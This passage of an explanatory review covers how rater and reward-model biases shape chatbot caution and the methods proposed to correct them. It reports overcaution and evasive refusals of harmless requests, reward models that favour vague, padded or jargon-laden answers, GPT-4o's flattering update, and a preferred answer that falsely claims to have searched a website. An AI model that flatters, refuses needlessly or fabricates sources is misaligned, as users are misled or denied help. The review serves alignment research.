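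In the worst case, a user asks how American presidential elections work, and the reward models strongly prefer a fluent answer with false figures to one that apologises, says it doesn't know and suggests Google. The preferred answer claims to have searched a government website and explains the Electoral College in three paragraphs. It says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 of them, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270.

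This doesn't prove that the crowdworkers would have chosen the false reply, because the reward models had learned only from text written by language models, and a researcher's carefully constructed falsehood may have been unlike anything in that data. But the workers weren't a strong defence against such answers. They had been told that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. Bai and colleagues concluded that once a model's errors become subtle enough, human feedback no longer penalizes them appropriately.

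An assistant trained on both kinds of comparison could therefore recommend therapy to a mildly annoyed user and confidently misinform the same user about elections. Its caution would depend on how sensitive a topic sounded rather than on how likely the assistant was to be wrong. It could answer a question about the maximum dose of paracetamol either cautiously or confidently.

### Written principles in place of harm ratings

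In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic stopped using human ratings of harm for training. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. When it gave a harmful reply, they told it to criticise the reply using a written principle and then rewrite it. They trained a fresh model on the rewritten replies, along with ordinary helpful ones.

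In the second stage, this new model wrote two replies to each provocation, and an AI judge chose between them according to one of 16 principles. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers combined 182,831 of these AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning as before.

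According to Bai and colleagues, the resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive". It still declined harmful requests, but it explained its objections. Replacing the raters doesn't fully explain this, because the rewritten replies had already given the model many examples of engaging with sensitive subjects safely. The principles also required more than harmlessness. Anthropic didn't collect human ratings under the same principles, so nobody knows whether crowdworkers with better instructions would have worked just as well.

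The company also changed its tests, asking new evaluators to choose the more harmless of two replies or, if both were equally harmless, the less evasive one. Under this rule, the harmlessness scores of the older assistant, which was trained on human ratings of harm, began to fall late in its training. Yet a separate measure of absolute harm showed it becoming less harmful over the same period. Bai and colleagues suspected that the assistant had been growing more evasive, which raised its scores under the old test but lowered them under the new one.

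This is some of the most direct evidence that instructions can reverse how raters treat caution, although Anthropic had also switched to a different supplier of workers, which may account for some of the change. The new rule also helps to explain why evaluators preferred the constitutional models, since Anthropic had designed those models not to be evasive, while the older model had learned from data that favoured evasion.

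Too much training on AI feedback made the assistant harsh towards users or led it to add the same comforting phrases to most replies to provocations. For example, when asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were valued and worthy. Anthropic found that rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. When the AI judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, it gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited these to between 40% and 60%, so that even an exaggerated preference was recorded as a mild one, and the trained assistant's replies became less extreme.

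### OpenAI's instruction to reward humility

Raters in public preference data slightly disliked hedges, but OpenAI appears to have taught its own raters to like them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and reports that it sometimes hedged too much on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed the factors involved and offered several possibilities, including that the pumpkin would be obliterated.

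The researchers suspected that their own instructions were partly responsible for this. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", which means acknowledging the limits of one's knowledge. Raters may then have rewarded any reply that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. Only about 40 contractors did the work, and usually only one judged each comparison, but a larger team with the same instructions would probably have had the same bias.

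This remains a suspicion, because Ouyang and colleagues didn't count how often the model hedged needlessly or train a version without the instruction. They also had a good reason for the instruction, since GPT-3, the model they started from, answered the pumpkin question by saying that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in.

A cautious tone didn't reliably keep InstructGPT from giving foolish answers. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that there was no clear answer, but that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. It added that there was no hard scientific evidence for these theories. A rater looking for humility would find plenty in this reply, but it omits that people shouldn't eat socks. The researchers blamed the underlying mistake on a shortage of questions with false premises in the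 training data, not on the raters.

### Reward models that go further than raters

A reward model can be more biased than the human choices it is trained on, because it learns whatever features help predict which answer raters preferred. If good answers often contain a bulleted list, the model can learn to reward lists, which are much easier to detect than good content.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how five features of an answer affect the choices of people and reward models: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A vague answer here is one that makes many broad statements and develops none of them. For each feature, GPT-4o wrote two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, differing mainly in that feature. People and four public reward models then chose between the versions.

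The researchers measured how closely having more of a feature went with winning, on a scale from −1 (the answer with more of it always loses) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the answer with more of it always wins). The average across the five features was −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked them, and +0.36 for a strong reward model, which clearly favoured them.

| Version of the answer | Chosen by people | Chosen by reward models |
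|---|---|---|
| Longer | 34% | 60% |
| More jargon | 21% | 48% |

The reward models also chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, and they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the vagueness pairs.

Part of the reward models' training data helps explain the gap. In 2,500 of its comparisons, when only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, 54.4% of the time. Those answers may have won for other reasons. Someone comparing two explanations of a disease may choose the one with technical terms because it is more accurate, and a reward model that can't check accuracy will learn to reward the terms instead. When Bharadwaj and colleagues held the rest of the answer roughly constant, people chose the version with more jargon only about a fifth of the time.

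Some of the apparent exaggeration in reward models' preferences arises because the percentages count how often one version got the higher score, however small the difference. If raters prefer lists 55% of the time, whatever the question, a reward model that learned this perfectly would score the list slightly higher every time, so its percentage would be 100%. This can't explain the results for length, where people and reward models had opposite preferences.

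Vagueness is the bias most relevant to caution. A vague answer about paracetamol might cover dosage, other medicines, alcohol and when to seek advice, without giving a number or naming cold remedies. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because vague claims are harder to prove wrong and so attract fewer penalties in the training data.

But three of the researchers made the human choices on vagueness, because the questions concerned their own field of language technology and required expert knowledge. Ordinary raters judged the other four features. The result for vagueness therefore shows that reward models choose vague answers more often than experts do. Hurried non-experts might have made the same choices as the reward models, in which case the models would be reproducing a human bias.

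AI judges had similar faults. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also favoured vague answers more than people did. A developer who replaces human raters with such judges avoids the raters' haste and fatigue, but may increase the reward for answers that mention everything without committing to anything.

### What each set of ratings teaches

Because Anthropic kept its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separate, other researchers can check what a model learns from each. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models, some on one set, some on the other and some on both. They then measured how often each kind gave the better answer the higher score. Their tests included XSTest, which contains dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process.

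| Test | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest: should answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| XSTest: should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Ordinary requests (easy) | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Polished answers that miss the instruction | 64.7% | 22.8% | 22.3% |

The models trained on harmlessness favoured a refusal almost every time, whether or not the request was dangerous, which is consistent with the evasiveness of Anthropic's assistant. The workers had mostly been provoking the model, so they probably voted on few harmless questions that only sound dangerous. Much of the over-refusal probably arose because the reward model extended the raters' reasonable preference for refusing to help with bank robbery to questions they never considered.

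Training on both sets of ratings corrected much of the problem, but the models still preferred the wrong response to about a third of the harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Adding the harmlessness ratings didn't help with polished answers that failed to follow the instruction. The models preferred those answers more than three-quarters of the time.

Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against superficially good answers, since the models trained on harmlessness alone did best on that test. But those models also rated the worse answer higher on easy, ordinary requests 82% of the time. They may simply have given full, fluent answers low scores, which would help on a test where the fluent answer is the worse one.

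The researchers also examined the networks to see why helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. About half of the neurons most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. The researchers copied these neurons' activity into a combined model. Activity from a helpfulness model tended to shift its verdicts on safety questions in one direction, while activity from a harmlessness model tended to shift them in the other. These results suggest that the aims conflict because models trained on the two sets of ratings use many of the same neurons in different ways.

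This competition is weaker in larger models. In the April 2022 paper, Anthropic's researchers multiplied the weight of the harmlessness comparisons by ten. This cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in their smallest reward model but by only 1.5% in their largest, which was 4,000 times the size. The researchers suggested that larger models are better at telling a reasonable request from a harmful one. The 2026 experiments used GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and other small models, so today's reward models may combine the two sets of ratings much better than the table implies.

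### Omission bias in the advice that chatbots give

Fine-tuning may also affect the advice chatbots give when people ask what they should do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas to people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. The models favoured doing nothing more often than the people did, so their omission bias was stronger.

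Most of the models were also biased towards the word "no", which people weren't. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias answers "no" when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether they should stay on the call rather than help, so its advice depends on how the user phrases the question.

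To find out where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned to work as a chatbot had them. The version with only its original training on text didn't, and neither did Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. This suggests that the biases come from something in the making of a chatbot rather than from fine-tuning in general.

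The raters aren't necessarily the cause. Turning a language model into a chatbot involves example answers, preference comparisons and safety training, and comparing the model before and after can't separate their effects. Developers might also have written cautious examples for it to imitate. Raters with omission bias, as in the case of the tennis player's silence, could have passed it on to the models. But the models' bias was stronger than people's, so copying alone doesn't explain it, and nobody has traced it to particular ratings.

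In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 218 dilemmas and eight models. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is injured and suffering, and a friend knows how to put it down humanely. In one version the friend will do so only if the driver says to, and in the other the friend will do so unless the driver stops them. A model that declines to intervene in both versions leaves the deer to suffer in the first and lets it be put down in the second, so it can't be following a consistent view about what should happen to the deer.

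The models did this in between 6% of dilemmas (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 55% (the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3). In all three families that the researchers tested at two sizes, the larger model did it less often. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49% in the smaller model and 11% in the larger one. Gemini's rate was low partly because of an opposite bias, as it chose to intervene in both versions of 23% of dilemmas.

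These rates probably overstate how often omission bias affects ordinary advice. Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which AI personas with different moral philosophies disagreed. The average rate was about 17% in a random sample of all their usable dilemmas, compared with 30% in the selected ones. A more basic problem is that "no" always meant doing nothing, so a model that answered no to every question would score 100% for omission bias even if it had no preference for inaction. The researchers didn't separate omission bias from the "no" bias that Cheung and colleagues had found, and they didn't compare models at different stages of training.

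Advice to do nothing is also different from an answer that leaves something out. A chatbot could advise a user not to intervene and explain its reasons fully, or recommend action and omit the main risk. The experiments on dilemmas therefore show that chatbots can have a human-like bias about acts and omissions, but they are little evidence of whether chatbots give incomplete answers.

### When user ratings rewarded flattery

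One widely publicized failure of training on user ratings involved flattery rather than caution. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. It praised users' poor ideas, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

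OpenAI had changed several things at once and didn't publish a test of each, so its diagnosis is informed but not proven. It is plausible, though, because a person who has just heard that their plan is brilliant has little reason to click thumbs-down, and any harm comes later. Suppose a user says they have been taking hot lemon sachets, which can contain paracetamol too, on top of eight paracetamol tablets and feel fine. If the model replied "That sounds sensible", the user's click would reflect how pleasant the answer was but not how dangerous.

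People may also react differently to flattery aimed at someone else. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, paid participants read replies to a stranger's opinion and chose the more flattering version only about half the time, while the AI judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. People might choose the flattering reply more often if the opinion were their own. A company could therefore get opposite results from the same two replies, depending on whether it asked the user or a reviewer.

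OpenAI released the update after users in small-scale tests had favoured it, even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users would probably have complained about cautious or critical answers, but a user who enjoys the flattery is unlikely to report it.

### Why over-refusal rates don't measure raters' bias

If ratings make systems too cautious, we would expect them to refuse many harmless requests. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 80,000 prompts that look harmful but aren't, including a harder subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. This suggests that many systems of the time reacted to how a request sounded, much as the small reward models trained on harmlessness did.

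Developers report their own refusal rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reported that the models refused well below 1% of harmless requests. Rates on OR-Bench's hard subset are much higher, but that subset contains prompts chosen because models had refused them, so a set of more ordinary requests will produce a lower rate. Comparing one developer's rates over time is safer, but only while the test stays the same.

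Neither kind of rate is enough to establish what caused the refusals. Raters may have preferred them, or followed instructions that made them the correct choice. The reward model may have extended a sensible preference for refusing dangerous questions to ones that only sound dangerous. An AI judge may also have made many of the comparisons. Developers can also change the relative weight of two sets of ratings without changing the ratings themselves, as Anthropic did in 2022, or add a separate filter that blocks a reply whatever the model has learned. A fall in the rate could likewise mean that raters have become less biased, or that the developer now gives their harm ratings less weight.

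Over-refusal rates also miss caution that stops short of refusal, since an evasive or incomplete answer may count as compliance. Training a model against refusals could therefore lower its over-refusal rate while making incomplete answers more common.

To isolate the raters' influence, a developer would have to train copies of one base model on ratings of the same paired answers, varying only the raters or their instructions. It would then have to check the resulting models for missing facts and false claims as well as refusals. Neither Anthropic's two papers nor OpenAI's accounts of InstructGPT and GPT-4o include such a comparison.

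## Methods for reducing the bias, and how well they work

Nobody has isolated the raters' influence on a trained model, so it is hard to predict how much improving the ratings would improve the model. Researchers have tried many ways to improve ratings, but a method that fixes one cause of bias may do nothing for another. For example, information can help a rater who doesn't know that some cold remedies contain paracetamol, but a rater who knows the facts and exaggerates the harm of a wrong dose needs to weigh that harm differently.

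### Showing raters what is missing

The most direct way to expose omissions is to write down what a good answer must contain before anyone reads the answers. For the paracetamol question, a pharmacist's list could include the daily limit, the warning about cold remedies and the advice for people with liver disease. Raters would then check each answer against the list. In the simple model, this raises d, the chance that a rater notices what a cautious answer lacks.

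AI graders also do better with narrow questions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, an OpenAI study, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) observed that language models were more accurate at judging one feature at a time, such as whether a reply contains an apology, than at rating a reply against a long policy. Their largest grader judged such features correctly 94% of the time, and their smallest only 44%.

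Good lists take a lot of work to make. Wu and colleagues needed more than 12,000 physician ratings to cover 100 medical cases. A list can also lead raters to overlook anything its writer forgot, and a system trained on it may learn to mention every item in passing without making the answer easier to use.

General criteria take less work to write. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses an AI judge to discourage refusals of harmless prompts. The judge grades each answer from 1 (no refusal) to 5 (a refusal that scolds the user or blocks even safe related requests). Grade 2 includes answers that hedge or leave out key details, so an incomplete answer counts as a mild refusal. But the judge still has to identify the key details.

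An AI critic can sometimes supply knowledge that raters lack. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to write criticisms of summaries, some of which were deliberately misleading. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared human reviewers with a critic based on GPT-4 at finding bugs in code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in programs that ChatGPT had written and described each one, which gave the researchers a known list of faults to check reviews against. Other contractors and the critic then reviewed the code. These human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but the critic caught substantially more of the hidden bugs.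 It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

The critic also reported problems that did not exist. Longer critiques covered more real bugs but contained more false alarms and quibbles, so the researchers added a setting that controls how many passages the critic comments on. False alarms can push ratings towards cautious answers, because a rater who believes one will mark down a correct direct answer. Contractors who edited the critic's draft wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer nonexistent problems than the critic's own.

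These tests measured the quality of reviews, so they don't show how a chatbot would change if it were trained on the assisted ratings. AI critics may also be less useful for finding missing facts than for finding bugs, since even the best AI method in Fox and colleagues' experiment missed most of the omissions in medical notes.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

Some faults become visible only when the user acts on the answer. *RLHS* tests whether raters judge answers better if they learn the outcome first. The researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the product details. A larger language model played the shopper, chose a product and indicated which of two conversations it preferred. For one chatbot, the model gave its preference immediately, and for the other, only after it was given information on whether the product met the shopper's requirements. The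 simulated outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot couldn't improve it by sounding optimistic.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with the two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
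| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Buying a product that failed the shopper's requirement was worth −1, buying nothing was worth 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product was worth 1. People were equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so a thumbs-up at the end of the chat could not have distinguished them. In one example, when a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate verdicts falsely said that two of the televisions had it, while the other truthfully said that none did.

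Even with this hindsight, participants learned whether a product was suitable only if they bought it. A chatbot that put someone off a good purchase would therefore not be marked down for it. Ratings collected this way could make chatbots overcautious instead of overconfident, unless raters also learn what they missed. The researchers tested a version with full information about the outcome, but only in simulation.

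The simulation also has to include the relevant facts. If the simulated person with a cold never has any hot lemon sachets, the answer that omits the warning will still look harmless.

### Separate scores for help and harm

Better information doesn't settle how heavily raters should weigh the harm they notice. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues took that decision away from individual raters. Besides ranking answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it passed them all. The researchers then trained a reward model, R, to predict helpfulness and a cost model, C, to predict harm. C is above zero for answers it considers unsafe and below zero for safe ones. Training looks for the behaviour that solves

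maximise average R, provided that average C + d ≤ 0

Here d is a safety margin that the developer chooses (it has nothing to do with the d in the simple model). In practice, the training algorithm maximises

average R − λ × (average C + d)

It raises the weight λ while the model breaks the limit and lowers it while the model keeps within it.

The changing weight matters because a fixed one can reward needless caution. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 8 and a cost of −1, and a refusal has a helpfulness of 0 and a cost of −2. Both are safe. If the weight on cost, λ, is fixed at 10, the refusal scores 20 and the full answer 18, so training favours the refusal because it is safer than necessary. If λ has fallen to 1 because the model is already within the limit, the full answer scores 9 and the refusal 2.

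Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The highest and lowest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than Safe RLHF. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of test prompts that drew harmful answers, as labelled by crowdworkers, fell from 53% to 2.5%. Human evaluators also found the final model much more helpful than the original, so it can't have become safer just by refusing everything. But the original was Alpaca-7B, a small model that was easy to improve, and the researchers also added new prompts that had exposed the model's weaknesses, so scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately doesn't explain all of the improvement.

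In a smaller comparison in the same paper, Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the first round's answers again, this time with a single overall verdict, and trained a model on those verdicts in the ordinary way. As judged by GPT-4, this model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF. These raters, who weighed helpfulness against harmlessness themselves, didn't push the model towards excessive caution. The training algorithm changed along with the ratings, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the raters' effect.

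A limit on *average* cost also lets very safe answers compensate for a dangerous one. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +5 average −0.4. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will stay within its limit, and proposes a version that does so with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty to enforce the limit during training, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances the two scores as the model writes.

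In all of these versions, the developer still has to choose how strict the limit should be, and may have its own reasons to exaggerate harm. Separate scores also don't expose omissions, because a rater who doesn't know that cold remedies contain paracetamol will give full marks for helpfulness to an answer that omits this.

### Rules in place of harm ratings

Ratings can make a model cautious even when raters follow good instructions, as OpenAI found in its work on rule-based rewards. Mu and colleagues first collected safety ratings from annotators who had spent months labelling similar prompts under detailed guidelines. The model trained on these ratings refused every harmless request in the test set.

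The cause was a shortage of bad refusals in the comparisons. Annotators had rated four replies to each prompt, but only about a third of the harmless prompts included a bad reply that refused. Across the data, refusals appeared as good replies three times as often as bad ones. The reward model therefore had few chances to learn that refusing a harmless request is wrong, and it scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety ratings made up only 1% of its training data. To fix the shortage, the researchers replaced one of the weaker replies to each harmless prompt with a refusal.

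They then compared the corrected human data with a reward based on rules. An AI grader estimates the probability that simple statements about a reply are true, for example that it refuses or that it criticises the user. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human ratings of helpfulness. Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers generated replies of known quality, from ideal to unacceptable, and had a program adjust the weights until the total reward ranked the replies correctly. People labelled only 518 replies, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

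| Training data | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness ratings only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

These figures come from blind evaluations by members of the research team. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, an average that drops sharply if either is low. By this measure, the rules did best, and using human safety ratings did worse than using no safety ratings.

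But F1 weights disallowed content and needless refusals equally, even though refusing to explain a joke does far less harm than telling someone how to poison a housemate. On a separate set of unsafe prompts from real conversations, the model trained with rules produced disallowed content about 4% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human safety ratings. Whether training with rules gave a better balance therefore depends on how much harm the disallowed replies could do.

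Rules can also preserve their writers' tastes. For many dangerous requests, OpenAI's ideal reply was a short apology and a statement that the model couldn't help. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment liked this kind of refusal least. Mu and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on an AI grader could magnify the grader's biases, and that rules are harder to write for subjective work such as essays.

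### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI changed its approach again for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model to choose between full compliance and refusal makes it react too strongly to the wording of a request. Their example is a question about the electrical set-up for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused to give the same information when the user began with "Tell me how to light" the charge.

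Safe-completion training scores what the model writes. One reward model gives the answer a safety score, s, from 0 for a serious violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance with it. Another gives it a helpfulness score, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer must be both safe and helpful to get any reward. The model can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or, if that would be unsafe, by explaining its refusal and offering something useful. When asked the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give figures but referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

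Multiplying the helpfulness score h by the safety score s can favour the less safe answer. With scores invented for illustration, a borderline answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.45, while a fully safe answer (s = 1) with h = 0.4 gets 0.4. The balance between caution and help therefore depends on how steeply s falls for small violations. An answer that omits the paracetamol warning breaks no safety policy, so it loses reward only if the helpfulness model gives it a lower score for the omission.

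Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users to test safe-completion training. They compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. In the first comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. On a four-point helpfulness scale, an AI grader rated the safe answers from the safe-completion version slightly higher for harmless and ambiguous prompts, and more than one point higher for malicious ones.

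That last gain follows partly from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and a useful alternative up to 3. The researchers also averaged helpfulness only over safe answers, so the two averages may cover answers to different prompts. The human evaluation avoids both problems. Between three and five outside reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

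| | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completion training) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh help and harm together. These results are good evidence that a developer can reduce bare refusals without making answers more dangerous overall.

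The controlled model became slightly less safe on malicious requests for illicit help. Yuan and colleagues think most of the extra failures were minor, because unsafe answers from safe-completion models tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Neither evaluation shows whether users knew what a safe completion had left out. GPT-5's answer included a statement that it was withholding figures, but the people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were fairly content with vague answers that did not mention leaving anything out. Training a model on such reactions might produce more undisclosed omissions.

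*ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the existing line between requests a model answers and those it refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and alternatives.

### Training raters and discounting their mistakes

Employers often train the people who appraise staff when their appraisals are inconsistent. In frame-of-reference training, raters learn what each standard means, score examples of good, average and poor work, and then compare their scores with an expert's. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in the meta-analysis *Rater Training Revisited*, put the average improvement in accuracy at about d = 0.50. At that size, a randomly chosen trained rater would be more accurate than a randomly chosen untrained one about 64% of the time.

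Accuracy here mostly means agreement with experts, so training raters would also pass on any bias the experts had. For AI answers, the training examples would have to include incomplete answers that look complete. OpenAI's experienced annotators still produced data that led a model to refuse everything, so training raters can't make up for a poor choice of answers to compare.

A developer could instead give less weight to choices that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a weight, w, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

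P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−w(r_A − r_B)))

An AI judge reads the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The weight is then

w = 1/(1 + exp(−s(t − D)))

where t is the threshold at which the weight falls to one half and s sets how sharply it falls. With s = 10 and t = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a weight of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets about 0.05. The method discounts the rater's choice rather than the question, so a rater who avoids a common trap still counts almost fully.

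Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to elicit known reasoning errors. They simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger dataset, a model trained on these choices in the ordinary way gave the unbiased answer only about 2% of the time. Training with the new weights raised this to 68%, compared with 42% for the original model before training. The smaller dataset showed the same pattern, but with only 21 test questions, the improvement over the original model could have been chance.

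How well the method works depends on how reliably the judge identifies the bias. For biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, training with the new weights raised the share of unbiased answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training, but for the four biases where the judge was close to guessing, the gain was one point at most. Judges that struggle to notice missing facts would therefore be a poor basis for discounting the votes of raters who overlook them.

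The test questions also had known right answers. When a rater prefers a refusal, the judge would have to decide whether the rater had exaggerated the harm or correctly recognised that it was serious. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI overrule what people say they want could be paternalistic.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose five predictions and a pilot study to test whether distress shifts raters' choices. They have no data yet, and testing some of the predictions would require companies' private records.

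### Replacing raters with AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired or rush, so a developer might hope it would remove human biases altogether. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge nearly 50,000 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena users had already voted on.

| | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals: won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
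| Ethical refusals: lost | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Ethical refusals: tied | 41% | 19% | 15% |
| Drop in win rate for an ethical refusal (points) | 32 | 12 | 23 |
| Drop in win rate for a technical refusal (points) | 20 | 20 | 29 |

The drops are adjusted for the answer's length, how closely it matched the prompt and what kind of answer it competed against. Both AI judges penalized ethical refusals less than users did, but neither was more lenient than users towards technical refusals.

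The AI judges declared fewer ties for every kind of answer, which explains some of the difference in wins. But when GPT-4o was the judge, the missing ties became wins and losses in nearly equal numbers for ordinary answers, and almost all became wins for ethical refusals. Pasch suggests that the judges' own safety training taught them to value such refusals, though the data can't confirm this.

Even so, both judges rejected ethical refusals more often than they chose them. A system trained on their choices should still learn to avoid such refusals on Arena-style prompts, though less strongly than one trained on users' votes.

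Pasch takes no position on whether users or AI judges are right. Users may undervalue a refusal that protects somebody else, and if so, the judges' leniency would correct a human bias. However, many of the ethical refusals in the Arena data seem to have been unnecessary, so the judges probably gave many of their higher ratings to unnecessary refusals. The disagreement still matters for newer models, since most of the models Li and colleagues tested in 2026 justified their refusals on ethical grounds.

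AI judges such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B also tend to overlook missing facts and favour vague answers, so replacing hurried raters with them would exchange one set of biases for another. Both models are now old, and newer judges may do better.

### Which methods researchers have tested on people

Several of these methods have improved a model in tests, but few of those tests used real raters both to give the training feedback and to judge the result.

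| Method | Feedback used in training | Judges of the result |
|---|---|---|
| AI critiques (McAleese and colleagues) | Contractors' ratings of critiques | Contractors |
| Verdicts after the outcome (*RLHS*) | An AI playing a shopper | 200 people |
| Separate scores with a limit (Dai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers' ratings | Crowdworkers and GPT-4 |
| Rule-based rewards (Mu and colleagues) | Human helpfulness ratings and an AI grader | The research team and an AI grader |
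| Safe completions (Yuan and colleagues) | Scores from two reward models | Outside reviewers and an AI grader |
| Discounting biased choices (Horter and colleagues) | Simulated biased choices | Questions with known answers |

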